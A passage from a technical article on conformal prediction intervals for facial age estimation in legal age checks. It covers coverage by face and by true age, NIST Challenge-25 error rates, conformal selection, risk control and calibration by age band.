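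The interval width of 4.65 years for the localised score is hard to believe. An interval that wide extends about 2.3 years on either side of its midpoint, so 90% of the midpoints would have to be roughly that close to the true age. In NIST's tests on visa photographs, the best algorithm placed only 71% of its estimates within three years of the true age.

The similarity weighting doesn't seem to explain the result either. Han and colleagues tried a setting so broad that the least similar training face had about 61% of the weight of an identical one. This makes the margins almost the same for everyone, yet the average width was 4.62 years, with coverage of 88.3%. The narrowest setting they tried gave wider intervals, at 6.22 years. The age comparison doesn't include a constant margin, which would have shown how much the weighting contributes.

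The intervals may be this narrow because the same people appear in both the training and the test photographs. IMDB-WIKI contains many pictures of the same celebrities, and Han and colleagues do not say that they kept each person's pictures together when they split the data. Such overlap would make the estimates look better than they would be for people who are not in the training photographs, although it would not explain why the other methods did so much worse. Until someone repeats the comparison with no person in both sets, a buyer should not expect intervals this narrow.

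### Coverage given the face

Varying the interval width usually brings coverage for easy and hard faces closer together, but the guarantee for a finite calibration set is still marginal. Coverage for a particular kind of face depends on the models that set the widths.

In the example with children and 60-year-olds, the normalised score gave exactly 90% coverage in both groups because the expected errors were correct. Suppose the second model predicts an error of 2.0 years for the older people instead of 4.0. Calibration then raises q from 2.06 to about 3.3. The margin is 3.9 years for the children, with 99% coverage, and 6.6 years for the older people, with 81% coverage. This is hardly better than with a constant margin. Overall coverage is still 90%, so the operator would notice the problem only by checking the two groups separately.

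Sesia and Candès prove that conformalized quantile regression approaches the target coverage given the face as the training and calibration sets grow. The proof assumes independent draws and quantile models that converge to the true quantiles, which a developer usually cannot verify for a neural network. Without such assumptions, no method can guarantee coverage for every individual face and keep the average interval length finite.

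Han and colleagues give a similar proof for the localised score, and it shows how slow the improvement can be. Their bound on the squared error of the estimated distributions shrinks in proportion to

n^(−2β/(2β+d))

where n is the number of training faces, β describes how smooth the distribution is and d is the number of features that describe a face. ResNet-34 summarises a picture in 512 numbers. With d = 512 and β = 2, halving the bound would take 2^129 times as many training faces, a number with 39 digits. Real faces probably vary in far fewer than 512 independent ways, so the method may improve much faster than this in practice, but the proof does not guarantee it.

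Developers therefore have to measure coverage on the people they care about. The age bands in the IMDB-WIKI results are too broad to show coverage near a legal age of 18, because the youngest band includes toddlers, 17-year-olds and 20-year-olds. If 17-year-olds made up 5% of that band and had only 50% coverage, the band as a whole could still have 90% coverage, as long as the others in it had about 92%.

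## Why average coverage can fail at a given true age

An age check with 90% marginal coverage could still miss the true age of every 17-year-old if 17-year-olds were a small enough share of its visitors. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) make the same point about a doctor whose predictions hold for 95% of patients but could fail for every patient under 25.

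### Three kinds of coverage

An operator might want coverage to hold on average, for each face, or at each true age. For a 90% interval, these are three different claims:

| Kind of coverage | Condition | Who it is about |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal coverage | P(interval contains true age) ≥ 0.90 | Everyone checked, taken together |
| Coverage given the face | P(interval contains true age, given face x) ≥ 0.90 for every x | People who look the same but may differ in age |
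| Coverage by true age | P(interval contains true age, given true age a) ≥ 0.90 for every a | People of the same age who may look different |

Coverage at every face or at every true age guarantees marginal coverage, which is a weighted average over faces or ages. Marginal coverage guarantees neither of the other two. The law is about people under a certain age, whatever they look like, so coverage given true age matters. Coverage given the face seems natural to ask for because an operator sees the customer's face and not their age.

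Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, measured how miss rates varied with the true label and with a visible feature in a set of 4,601 emails. The task was to label each message as spam or ordinary email, with a target miss rate of 5%. Vovk calibrated on 999 messages, tested on 1,000 others and repeated this for eight random splits. On average, the predictions missed the correct label for 5.75% of all messages, but for 3.64% of ordinary email and 9.06% of spam. The miss rate was also higher for messages with few dollar signs (6.70%) than for messages with many (2.86%).

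Aiming for the smallest possible intervals can make such gaps worse. Lei and Wasserman (2012), in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*, give an example with two independent quantities, x and y, that both follow a standard bell curve. Knowing x doesn't help predict y, so a sensible 90% interval for y would be the same for every x. But the smallest region that contains 90% of all pairs is a disc, which reaches that average because high coverage at common values of x offsets low coverage at rare ones. At x = 0, where observations are most common, the slice through the disc contains y about 97% of the time. At x = 2 the figure is only 56%, and beyond x = 2.15 there is no interval at all.

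### Why no method can guarantee coverage for every face

Vovk, and separately Lei and Wasserman, prove that no method can guarantee coverage given the face for every possible population and still produce useful intervals. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a short proof, which applies to ages as follows.

Suppose a developer uses data from n people and claims 90% coverage for every face, whatever the population. Let x be any face, say a toddler's, and choose any age, say 70. A second population could be identical to the real one, except that a tiny share ε of its members are 70 years old and have exactly the face x. Everyone with that face would then be 70. The developer's claim applies to this population too, so the interval for x must contain 70 with probability at least 90%.

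The developer would almost never notice the difference between the two populations, because the chance that a sample of n people includes any of the added 70-year-olds is at most nε. With 1,000 people and an ε of one in a million, that is 0.1%. The method must therefore treat x almost the same way in the real population, so its interval there must contain 70 with a probability of at least 89.9%. Since ε can be as small as we like, the bound rises to 90%. The same reasoning applies to ages 3, 17 and 104, and to every other face.

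The proof assumes that no exact picture makes up a measurable share of the population. This holds in practice for photographs, because two almost never match in every pixel. If one picture recurred often enough, the developer could calibrate on its copies alone.

Barber and colleagues state the result for a quantity with no upper limit, where the interval has infinite expected length. Ages are bounded, so the interval is finite but uninformative. If possible ages run from 0 to 110 and each must be in the interval with at least 90% probability, the average length is at least 0.9 × 110 = 99 years. Vovk proves the equivalent for a finite list of labels, where the prediction set contains, on average, at least 90% of the list.

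A method can reach this limit without using the picture. It reports "0 to 110" for a random nine in ten customers and an empty interval for the rest. Coverage is then exactly 90% for every face and at every true age, but the intervals are useless for an age check.

Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that the theorem also rules out a method whose intervals are wide only when the data are badly behaved. A method that guarantees coverage for every face in every population must give uninformative intervals even in populations where the data are well behaved.

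### Guarantees for groups of faces

Barber and colleagues also examine a weaker guarantee, 90% coverage in every group of faces that makes up at least 5% of customers. A developer can achieve this by raising marginal coverage to 99.5%. The intervals then miss 0.5% of all customers, and even if all the missed customers were in one group of 5%, they would make up 10% of that group.

This solution is crude, but Barber and colleagues prove that essentially no better one exists. Any method with this guarantee has intervals that are on average at least about as long as the shortest possible 99.5% intervals. If the errors follow the same bell curve for every face, with a standard deviation of 3.7 years, the margin grows from 6.1 to 10.4 years.

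The guarantee requires such wide intervals because it covers every possible group, including groups of faces with nothing in common. A developer could instead consider only groups of similar faces, such as everyone whose features are within some distance of the customer's. With enough data, Barber and colleagues can guarantee coverage for all such groups that contain at least 5% of faces, with intervals nearly as narrow as the best of their kind. For a network that describes each face by 512 numbers, their condition comes to more than two million calibration faces, ignoring a constant that they do not specify.

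The easiest option is to choose a limited number of groups in advance. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) lists this as one way to partly avoid the impossibility result, along with coverage by label, which in an age check is coverage by true age. Both are possible because the calibration set can contain many members of each group. A developer will probably never see the same picture twice, but can collect photos of hundreds of 17-year-olds and calibrate separately for each band of true ages.

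The groups that need coverage have to be chosen, because intervals that miss some people's ages can't provide it for every group. *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (2024) defines full conditional validity as coverage in every group that makes up a positive share of the population, whether the group is defined by faces, ages or both. Once the interval for each face is fixed, the people whose intervals miss their true age form such a group, and their coverage is zero.

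### Exact coverage for every face, but not at age 17

Even if a developer knew the population so well that the impossibility result no longer mattered, and could calculate the exact 90% interval for each face, those intervals would not give 90% coverage at each true age.

Take a population whose true ages follow a bell curve with a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 10 years. The face gives a reading of the true age plus random noise, which has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 4 years. The best estimate combines the reading with what the developer knows about the population:

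estimate = 30 + 0.862 × (reading − 30), where 0.862 = 10² / (10² + 4²)

Among people with the same reading, true ages follow a bell curve around this estimate with a standard deviation of 10 × 4 / √(10² + 4²) = 3.71 years. The exact 90% interval is therefore the estimate plus or minus 1.645 × 3.71 = 6.1 years. Someone with a reading of 17 gets an estimate of 18.8 and an interval of 12.7 to 24.9. For every reading, 5% of people are younger than their interval and 5% are older. Split conformal prediction with a large calibration set would give the same margin.

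Now group the same people by true age:

| True age | Average estimate | Interval entirely above true age | Interval entirely below true age | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.8 | 16.6% | 0.5% | 82.9% |
| 13 | 15.3 | 13.8% | 0.7% | 85.5% |
| 17 | 18.8 | 10.5% | 1.1% | 88.4% |
| 20 | 21.4 | 8.5% | 1.5% | 90.0% |
| 30 | 30.0 | 3.8% | 3.8% | 92.4% |
| 50 | 47.2 | 0.5% | 16.6% | 82.9% |
| 60 | 55.9 | 0.1% | 28.4% | 71.5% |

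For 17-year-olds, the interval is entirely above their true age 10.5% of the time, more than twice the average of 5%. Their total coverage of 88.4% does not look alarming, because the interval is entirely below their true age only 1.1% of the time. Not all of the 10.5% would pass an age check set at 18, since the lower end of the interval has to reach 18, not just exceed 17.

Average coverage can fail at a given true age because the best estimate moves every reading towards the common ages. Among people with a reading of 17, some are 13-year-olds who look four years older than they are, and some are 21-year-olds who look four years younger. Errors of four years are equally likely in both directions, but this population has 2.8 times as many 21-year-olds as 13-year-olds. People who look 17 are therefore 18.8 on average, so 18.8 is the best estimate for a reading of 17.

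Readings for 17-year-olds average 17 because the noise has a mean of zero, so the adjustment makes their estimates 1.8 years too high on average. It makes estimates for 43-year-olds 1.8 years too low on average. An estimator trained to minimise squared error learns to make this kind of adjustment, because squared error is smallest when the model outputs the average age of people in the training data with similar faces.

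A less noisy reading helps, but a larger calibration set does not, because the margin of 6.1 years is already exact. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2 years instead of 4, the formula adds only half a year at age 17, and 7.8% of 17-year-olds get an interval entirely above their age. If the standard deviation is 8 years, the formula adds 5.1 years and the share rises to 14.3%, even though the margin widens to 10.3 years.

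The developer could also leave the reading uncorrected and report it plus or minus 6.6 years. This gives 90% coverage at every true age, with 5% of people older than their interval and 5% younger, and the intervals are only about a year wider. But coverage is then no longer exact for each face, as it is in this population when the reading is corrected for the common ages. Someone with a reading of 17 gets an interval of 10.4 to 23.6, and among people with that reading, 9.9% are older than the interval and 1.2% are younger.

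### Signed errors at different ages

In this example, the mean signed error over the whole population is zero because overestimates of young people's ages cancel underestimates of older people's. A small overall mean error, such as NIST's −0.19 years for neurotechnology-000, is therefore not evidence that an algorithm estimates teenagers' ages correctly. A larger mean error, such as incode-000's +1.48 years, could come from overestimating by about a year and a half at every age, or from overestimating by much more at some ages and underestimating at others.

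As expected, the collarbone model of Venema and colleagues tended to underestimate older people's ages and overestimate younger people's. When scans of both collarbones were available, the researchers averaged the two estimates. Averaging reduces random error, but if both estimates for a 17-year-old are too high, their average will also be too high.

A buyer of a face age estimator needs its mean signed error at each age near the legal limit. Hanaoka and colleagues publish mean signed errors by demographic group for 33 algorithms, measured on application photographs. They also publish separate tables of performance by age and for children. The application photographs start at age 14, so errors for 13-year-olds have to come from another collection, such as the visa photographs.

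In the worked example, the margin is held at 6.1 years and the spread of the estimates at each age at 3.4 years. With no signed error at 17, 3.8% of 17-year-olds get an interval entirely above their age. This rises to 10.5% with a signed error of +1.8 years and 18% with +3 years. Adding a year or so to the estimates can therefore matter more than a similar change in mean absolute error would suggest.

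### Testing coverage by age band

The direct test is to run the finished system on people of known age who were in neither the training set nor the calibration set, sort them into age bands and count how many intervals contain the true age. With m people in a band and a coverage of p, the standard error of the result is

√(p(1 − p) / m)

For 90% coverage, the standard error of measured coverage is 3 percentage points with 100 people and about 1 point with 1,000. In an age band of 100 people, measured coverage will usually fall between 84% and 96% even when true coverage is exactly 90%.

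The tester should count intervals entirely above the true age separately from those entirely below it. In the worked example, 17-year-olds have 88.4% coverage instead of 90%, and the tester would need about 2,800 of them for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. However, 10.5% of their intervals are entirely above their true age instead of 5%, and a sample of about 150 is enough to detect that difference. For a legal age limit, this kind of miss also matters more because it can lead to a false acceptance.

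Several things can distort the results:

- The formula counts people, not pictures, so extra pictures of the same boy of 17 add little.
- Wide bands hide differences. In the example, the share of intervals entirely above the true age falls from 13.8% at 13 to 8.5% at 20, so a single band for ages 13 to 20 would show neither figure.
- Testing many bands produces false alarms. With 20 bands and correct coverage in all of them, about one will fall outside its 95% range by chance.
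- An unlucky calibration set can lower coverage in most bands at once, which has nothing to do with age.

Published coverage figures for facial age estimation at single ages between 13 and 20 are hard to find. Han and colleagues use age bands too broad to provide them, and the overall figure from Dong and colleagues doesn't separate ages. Neither result shows whether the intervals that miss a 17-year-old's true age are too high or too low.

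### Diagnostics that predict the misses

Sorting people into groups to check coverage works well for age, which is a single number, but not for faces, which can differ in hundreds of ways. A common summary is the coverage gap, the average absolute difference between each group's coverage and the target. If every group had 100 people and a true coverage of exactly 90%, matching the target, chance alone would still produce a measured gap of about 2.4 percentage points on average.

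Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues propose an alternative test of whether coverage varies between people in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2026, first released December 2025). The tester records whether each person's interval contained their true age, then trains a classifier to predict this from the person's features. If coverage is 90% for everyone, no classifier can do better on average than always answering "90%". A classifier that does better on people it was not trained on is evidence that coverage varies.

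In the earlier example with equal numbers of children and 60-year-olds, a constant margin gave roughly 100% and 80% coverage. One way to score a prediction of whether an interval contains the true age is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Always predicting 90% gives an average score of 0.01 for the children and 0.17 for the 60-year-olds, or 0.09 overall. A classifier that has learned the true rates scores 0 and 0.16, or 0.08 overall.

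The difference of 0.01 is the average squared distance between the true coverage and the target, in this case 0.10 squared. Braun and colleagues call this measure the excess risk of the target coverage. An imperfect classifier can only lower its expected value, so apart from sampling error the measure does not exaggerate the problem. With a different scoring rule, it estimates the average distance in percentage points. In one of their illustrations, the coverage of an ordinary conformal method missed the target by about 7.6 points on average.

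*Conformal Prediction Assessment* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, March 2026) describes a similar method. It uses half of the data to build the intervals and the other half to train a classifier that estimates coverage for each person, then averages the results over five random splits. It reports undercoverage and overcoverage separately. In the example with children and 60-year-olds, the average shortfall and the average excess would each be about 5 percentage points over all visitors. The index uses the estimated coverage directly, so with little data, noise in the classifier can create the appearance of a coverage problem where there is none.

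Zhou and colleagues also prove that, for a constant margin and under some regularity conditions, coverage given the features approaches a limit as the amount of data grows, but that limit may not be the target. For example, if coverage is poor for blurred pictures in a test with plenty of data, collecting more pictures of the same kind may not fix it.

Used as designed, both diagnostics would detect no problem in the worked example with the bell curves. Coverage is exactly 90% for every face, so no classifier that sees only the face can predict which intervals will miss. Because the test people's ages are known, the tester can instead give the classifier the true age and have it predict only whether the interval is entirely above that age. The baseline rate is then 5%, and with enough data the classifier would estimate the true rate as 3.8% at age 30 and 10.5% at age 17.

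Braun and colleagues mention an existing measure that also groups people by outcome. A classifier can estimate the coverage rate at 17 using results for 16- and 18-year-olds as well, whereas separate age bands treat each band on its own. The classifier therefore needs less data if the rate changes gradually with age, but it can hide a sudden change at a single age.

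## What an interval guarantees when it decides who passes

When the legal age is 18, the operator accepts a customer if the interval's lower bound is at least 18, refuses the customer if the upper bound is below 18, and refers everyone else. Marginal coverage limits how often this rule makes a mistake, but the limit can be very loose for minors.

### From coverage to wrong decisions

When the rule accepts a minor, the lower bound is at least 18 and the true age is below 18, so the lower bound is higher than the true age. At most a share α of all people checked have a lower bound that is too high. Therefore:

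P(minor and accepted) ≤ α

Here α is the miss rate of the lower bound alone. It is 5% for a one-sided 95% bound but can reach 10% for the lower end of a two-sided 90% interval.

Operators and regulators usually ask about two other quantities. The false acceptance rate is the share of minors who pass, and an operator may also want to know what share of the accepted customers are minors. Dividing the inequality by the size of each group gives:

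false acceptance rate ≤ α / share of minors among all customers

share of minors among those accepted ≤ α / share of customers accepted

Suppose a shop checks 1,000 customers, of whom 100 are minors, and α is 5%. About 50 customers may have a lower bound above their true age. If all 50 are minors and their lower bounds reach 18, half of the minors pass and the guarantee still holds. If only 50 of the 1,000 customers are minors, the limit on the share of minors who pass is 5% / 5% = 100%, so the guarantee would hold even if every minor passed.

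The same guarantee protects adults much better. If the upper bound also has a miss rate of 5%, the rule wrongly refuses at most 5% / 90% = 5.6% of the adults in this shop.

The limit on the share of minors among accepted customers is useful when most customers pass. If the shop accepts 700 of the 1,000, at most about 7% of those accepted are minors. If it accepts only 100, up to 50% could be minors.

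Jin and Candès (2022), in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values*, show that when few cases pass, most of them can be errors. In their data, only 3% of the molecules were active against an HIV target. They selected every molecule whose conformal prediction set contained "active" and nothing else. About 80% of the selected molecules were inactive at 90% coverage, and more than 35% were inactive at 99% coverage. At 90% coverage they selected only about a tenth of the molecules, so α (10%) divided by the share selected was close to 100%.

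### Who passes in the bell-curve example

In the earlier bell-curve population, with its mean age of 30, the exact 90% interval is the estimate plus or minus 6.1 years. The rule therefore accepts anyone with an estimated age of at least 24.1 and refuses anyone with an estimate below 11.9. The results by true age are:

| True age | Accepted | Referred | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 60% | 40% |
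| 14 | 1% | 88% | 11% |
| 17 | 6% | 92% | 2% |
| Just short of 18 | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| 21 | 29% | 71% | 0% |
| 24 | 58% | 42% | 0% |
| 30 | 96% | 4% | 0% |

Minors make up 11.5% of this population, and 5% of people are younger than their lower bound. The conversion therefore allows a false acceptance rate of up to 43%, but the actual rate is 2.6%. Minors could make up as much as 6.8% of those accepted, but they actually make up 0.4%. The actual rates are so much lower because most people whose lower bound is above their true age are adults. A 30-year-old with a lower bound of 31 counts as a miss, but accepting them is correct.

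The 2.6% rate is an average over all minors, including young children, who almost never pass. On a website whose underage visitors are all 17, the rate would be about 6%, and for those about to turn 18 it would be nearly 10%.

An operator could try to guarantee a low false acceptance rate by choosing a very small α. If 10% of customers are minors, limiting the rate to 1% requires α = 0.1%. In the example, the margin then grows from 6.1 to 11.5 years, so customers need an estimated age of 29.5 to pass. The operator would have to refer 91% of 24-year-olds and 44% of 30-year-olds. The calibration set would also need at least 999 people.

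### Challenge-T as a lower bound

For a legal age of 18, a Challenge-T rule amounts to subtracting T − 18 from the estimate and requiring the result to be at least 18:

estimated age ≥ T exactly when estimated age − (T − 18) ≥ 18

Challenge-25 is therefore a lower bound with a constant margin of seven years. In the example with 19 calibration faces, the one-sided 95% margin was 6.5 years, equivalent to Challenge-24.5. The conformal procedure sets the margin from measured errors to reach a chosen coverage, whereas an operator using Challenge-T usually picks a round number and then measures the consequences. Using a margin that varies with the face works like raising T for blurred pictures.

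NIST does not recommend a value of T, since applications and laws differ. It measures what each value does, mainly on the application photographs. In its notation, NIST writes FPR(17, 25) for the share of 17-year-olds with an estimated age of at least 25. The table shows the results that Hanaoka and colleagues published in May 2024 for the first six algorithms:

| Algorithm | 17-year-olds accepted, T = 25 | 17-year-olds accepted, T = 28 | Adults referred, T = 25 | Adults referred, T = 28 |
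|---|---|---|---|---|
| incode-000 | 4.7% | 1.5% | 12.0% | 18.4% |
| roc-000 | 10.3% | 2.3% | 9.9% | 15.7% |
| yoti-001 | 11.0% | 4.0% | 8.2% | 13.7% |
| dermalog-001 | 13.4% | 4.1% | 12.2% | 19.3% |
| unissey-001 | 19.1% | 6.4% | 9.1% | 15.5% |
| neurotechnology-000 | 35.3% | 12.3% | 10.7% | 20.9% |

The rates for 17-year-olds are averages over 12 groups, one for each combination of two sexes and six regions of birth. The rates for adults weight every age from 18 to 71 equally, so a website with mostly young customers would refer a larger share of adults.

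The choice of algorithm matters at least as much as the choice of T. At T = 25, incode-000 and neurotechnology-000 refer similar shares of adults, but neurotechnology-000 accepts more than seven times as many 17-year-olds. Even at T = 28, neurotechnology-000 refers substantially more adults and accepts substantially more 17-year-olds than incode-000 does at T = 25. Neurotechnology-000's mean signed error on visa photographs was nevertheless almost zero.

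A perfect estimator with T = 25 would refer every adult under 25, which is 7 of the 54 ages from 18 to 71, or 13%. All six algorithms refer fewer adults because they overestimate the ages of many people under 25. This spares those adults a document check but also lets minors through. In later NIST results, Biometric Update found that the algorithms accepted on average about 51% to 70% of 24-year-olds at T = 25, depending on demographic group.

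Raising T from 25 to 28 cuts the acceptance rate for 17-year-olds to between about a fifth and just over a third of what it was. In the bell-curve example, the same change would cut it to about a ninth, from 3.6% to 0.4%. The real rates may fall more slowly because each one averages 12 groups with different errors, and because large overestimates may be more common than a bell curve predicts. An operator who uses a bell curve to choose T could therefore overestimate how much a higher value reduces the acceptance rate.

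To help operators choose T, Hanaoka and colleagues combine the false acceptance rates at ages 13 to 17 into one index that gives less weight to the younger ages. For roc-000, the index falls from 0.131 at T = 22 to 0.030 at T = 25, 0.006 at T = 28 and 0.001 at T = 31. Over the same range, the share of adults referred rises from 4.9% to 22.1%. The researchers offer the index as an illustration, since each operator has to set its own weights based on how many people of each age it expects to try to get in.

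These weights matter because false acceptance rises steeply with age. At T = 25, roc-000 accepted 2.0% of 14-year-olds and 10.3% of 17-year-olds. A vendor could report a lower rate for "minors" by testing more 14-year-olds, without changing the software.

For a legal age of 21, Challenge-25 leaves a margin of only four years. Biometric Update reports that three newer algorithms, regula-000, roc-002 and yoti-004, accepted between 12.0% and 16.4% of 20-year-olds at T = 25, and between 3.1% and 3.7% at T = 28.

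The best rates for a legal age of 18 have also fallen, though the difference is within the margin of error. Biometric Update's *Age estimation leaders emerge in NIST evaluation* gives 2.4%, plus or minus 1.1 percentage points, for an Idemia algorithm at T = 25 in October 2024. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* gives 1.7%, plus or minus 1.0, for a Dermalog algorithm in May 2026. Both figures probably refer to 17-year-olds, because the range that Biometric Update quoted for the first six algorithms matches the rates at age 17 in the table.

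Poor photo quality can undo such gains. In the first round, Dermalog's rate at T = 25 was 33.0% on border photographs, compared with 13.4% on application photographs.

### Limiting the share of minors among those accepted

Jin and Candès developed conformal selection to control errors among the cases that a screening procedure selects. In an age check, it limits the expected share of minors among the accepted customers to a chosen level q. The operator handles customers in batches and first computes a p-value for each one. For an estimated age â and n calibration people, it is:

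p = (1 + number of calibration people overestimated by more than â − 18) / (n + 1)

A small p-value is strong evidence that the customer is over 18. The p-value is also the smallest α at which the customer's one-sided lower bound reaches 18. In the example with 19 calibration faces, a customer with an estimate of 24.0 is under 18 only if the model has overestimated their age by more than 6.0 years. One calibration error, +6.5, is that large, so p = 2/20 = 0.10. This matches the earlier result, where the customer passed with a 90% lower bound but not with a 95% one.

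The operator then applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard method for testing many hypotheses at once:

1. Sort the p-values of the m customers in the batch from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most q × k/m.
3. Accept the k customers with the smallest p-values and refer the others.

Suppose q is 5% and ten customers have p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.009, 0.018, 0.024, 0.041, 0.12, 0.30, 0.55 and 0.90. The fifth p-value is below its limit of 0.025, but the sixth is above its limit of 0.030, and all the later ones are above their limits too. The operator therefore accepts five customers. An ordinary 95% lower bound would accept six, because it uses a limit of 0.05 for every customer.

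The procedure is stricter because it accounts for how many customers pass. Its final limit, α, is q times the share accepted, so that α / share accepted equals q. The operator gets the desired limit without knowing in advance how many customers will pass.

With this p-value, the actual share of minors is usually far below q, because the calibration errors of 50-year-olds count as much as those of 17-year-olds. Jin and Candès recommend a different score that uses up more of the allowance. For an age check, it leads to:

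p = (1 + number of calibration minors with a higher estimate than the customer) / (n + 1)

Large calibration sets and batches then bring the share of minors among those accepted close to q. But a small share can still include many of the minors who try. In the bell-curve example, q = 1% leads to a minimum estimate of about 22.3, and 16% of 17-year-olds pass. With q = 5%, the minimum falls to 17.1 and 69% pass. Accepted minors remain a small fraction of everyone accepted because this population has so many adults. If only 5% of customers were minors, the operator could meet a 5% limit by accepting everyone.

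The limit also applies to an average over batches, and a batch with nobody accepted counts as zero errors. *Selection from Hierarchical Data with Conformal e-values* (2025) states this convention. Suppose an operator accepts nobody in 19 small batches and one person, a minor, in the twentieth. The average share of minors is 5%, although the only person accepted was a minor. Large batches with many acceptances avoid this problem.

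Many websites cannot wait for a batch because each customer expects an answer within seconds. *Confidence on the Focal* (2024) also considers selecting cases with a fixed limit on the p-value, which allows immediate decisions. With the first p-value above, a fixed limit gives the ordinary one-sided lower bound again. This controls the share of all customers who are minors and pass, but no longer controls the share of accepted customers who are minors.

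Conformal selection can also limit the expected share of adults among the customers it selects for refusal. To do this, the operator reverses the sign of the ages and does a separate run with its own q.

### Choosing the margin by its consequences

Conformal risk control replaces the question of whether an interval contains the true age with a loss that the operator defines. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, require a loss that never increases as the system becomes more cautious. In an age check, being more cautious means using a larger margin λ. If L(λ) is a calibration person's loss at that margin and B is the largest possible loss, the developer picks the smallest λ for which:

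(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The expected loss for the next customer is then at most α. The proof resembles the one for split conformal prediction. If the developer knew the customer's loss, they could pick the smallest margin at which the average loss over all n+1 people is at most α. By exchangeability, the customer's expected loss at that margin would also be at most α. Since the customer's loss is unknown, the formula uses the largest possible value, B. The resulting margin is at least as large, and a larger margin cannot increase the loss.

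If the loss is 1 when the interval misses the true age and 0 otherwise, the method reduces to split conformal prediction. For a legal age limit, the loss can be 1 when a minor passes and 0 otherwise. With 1,999 people in the calibration set and α = 0.5%, at most nine minors in that set may pass, because (9 + 1)/2,000 = 0.5%. The developer sets T just above the tenth-highest estimate among those minors.

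This loss counts only errors that affect the decision, so the margin can be smaller. In the bell-curve example, limiting accepted minors to 0.5% of all customers requires a T of about 23.2. A one-sided 99.5% lower bound gives the same guarantee but requires an estimate of 27.6. The operator would refer 32% of 24-year-olds in the first case and 79% in the second.

The guarantee still applies to the average loss over everyone checked, including adults, whose loss is always zero. At T = 23.2, the false acceptance rate is 4.3% among all minors and about 10% among 17-year-olds. An operator could multiply a target rate for minors by the share of minors to get α, but would need to know that share. Calibrating on minors alone avoids the need to know it.

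An operator might also want the loss to count inconvenience to adults, for example with a loss of 1 for accepting a minor and 0.1 for referring an adult. This loss can rise with the margin, because a larger margin means more referrals. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the guarantee can then fail almost completely, with an expected loss close to B whatever the target.

They suggest replacing each person's loss at a given margin with the highest loss at that margin or any larger one. This restores the guarantee, but it works well only if the loss hardly rises as the margin grows. In the example, every adult is referred once the margin is large enough, so each adult would count as a loss of 0.1 even at the smallest margin. The method could then no longer distinguish a margin that spares adults a referral from one that doesn't.

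*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this correction with one applied to the average loss of the whole calibration set. Correcting the average is less pessimistic, but the guarantee holds only in the limit as the calibration set grows. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) bases the guarantee on stability, which is roughly how little the chosen setting depends on any one person's data. When the loss never increases with the margin, the usual method is stable enough to give the original guarantee.

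### A test with age groups on UTKFace

Xu, Guo and Wei (2024), in *Conformal Risk Control for Ordinal Classification*, applied risk control to faces from UTKFace. They divided ages below 100 into 20 groups of five years and trained a ResNet-34 network to give each group a probability. For each face, the method outputs a range of neighbouring groups, such as 15 to 29. It starts with one group and adds neighbours until the range reaches a size determined by calibration.

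The experiments used two kinds of loss. The first sets a penalty for each age group, which applies when the predicted range leaves out the person's true group. The second grows with the distance between the true group and the nearest group in the range. In one version of the first, the penalty for missing someone aged 0 to 19 was twice the penalty for missing an older person. The results were averaged over 100 random splits of about 17,000 images, with half used for calibration and half for testing.

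When errors on young people counted double, the measured average loss matched every target from 0.5% to 20%. When the researchers fixed the average range at three age groups, the double weighting also shifted the ranges towards younger ages. Developers can therefore choose which errors to make less often while keeping the overall loss under control.

The distance-based loss levelled off at 0.016, even when the target was higher, because each range had already shrunk to a single group and could not narrow further. The largest possible distance is 19 groups, so a loss of 0.016 corresponds to an average distance of about 0.3 groups.

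The age groups are too coarse for a legal age of 18, because the 15 to 19 group includes both 17- and 18-year-olds. An operator could safely accept only customers whose range starts at 20 or later, so it would have to refer 18- and 19-year-olds even when the model identifies their age group correctly.

The double penalty is also the same whether the range falls above or below the true age. For a boy of 17, a range of 20 to 29 gets the same penalty as a range of 5 to 14, although only the first would let him pass. A loss that penalizes only ranges entirely above the true age would suit an age check better.

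Doubling the weight on misses among young people also doesn't guarantee a particular miss rate for them. Suppose one customer in five is under 20, and a miss has a weight of 1 for them and 0.5 for everyone else. With a 5% target for the weighted miss rate, the method could miss 25% of the under-20s if it missed nobody else. Xu and colleagues leave open how the choice of weights affects coverage within each age group.

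## Calibrating separately by true age

A developer can calibrate on 17-year-olds separately so that their coverage doesn't depend on an average over all customers. In Mondrian calibration, the developer splits the calibration set into categories and computes a separate quantile for each. If the categories are bands of true age, statisticians call this label-conditional calibration, because true age is the label the model predicts.

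The operator doesn't know a new customer's true age, and so can't tell which band's quantile to use. The software therefore tests each possible age against the quantile for that age's band and keeps the ages that fit.

### Testing every possible age

The procedure has four steps:

1. Sort the calibration people into bands of true age.
2. In each band, sort the scores and take the one in position ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, where n is the number of people in that band. This is the band's margin.
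3. For a new customer, compute the score of every candidate age and compare it with the margin of the band that contains that age.
4. Report every candidate age whose score is no larger than the margin.

Suppose the score is the absolute error and a customer's estimated age is 22.5. With these invented margins, the candidate ages are:

| Band of true age | Margin in years | Ages within the margin of 22.5 | Ages kept |
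|---|---|---|---|
| 13–17 | 5.0 | 17.5 to 27.5 | 17.5 to 18 |
| 18–20 | 2.0 | 20.5 to 24.5 | 20.5 to 21 |
| 21 and over | 4.5 | 18 to 27 | 21 to 27 |

The result is two separate ranges, 17.5 to 18 and 20.5 to 27. Age 19 is excluded because this model is rarely off by more than two years for 18- to 20-year-olds. Age 17.8 is included because the model sometimes overestimates teenagers' ages by almost five years. A model trained mostly on people of about 20 could make errors like these.

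The guarantee for 13- to 17-year-olds depends on the half-year below 18, so reporting only 20.5 to 27 would invalidate it. An operator with a legal age of 18 therefore has to refer this customer.

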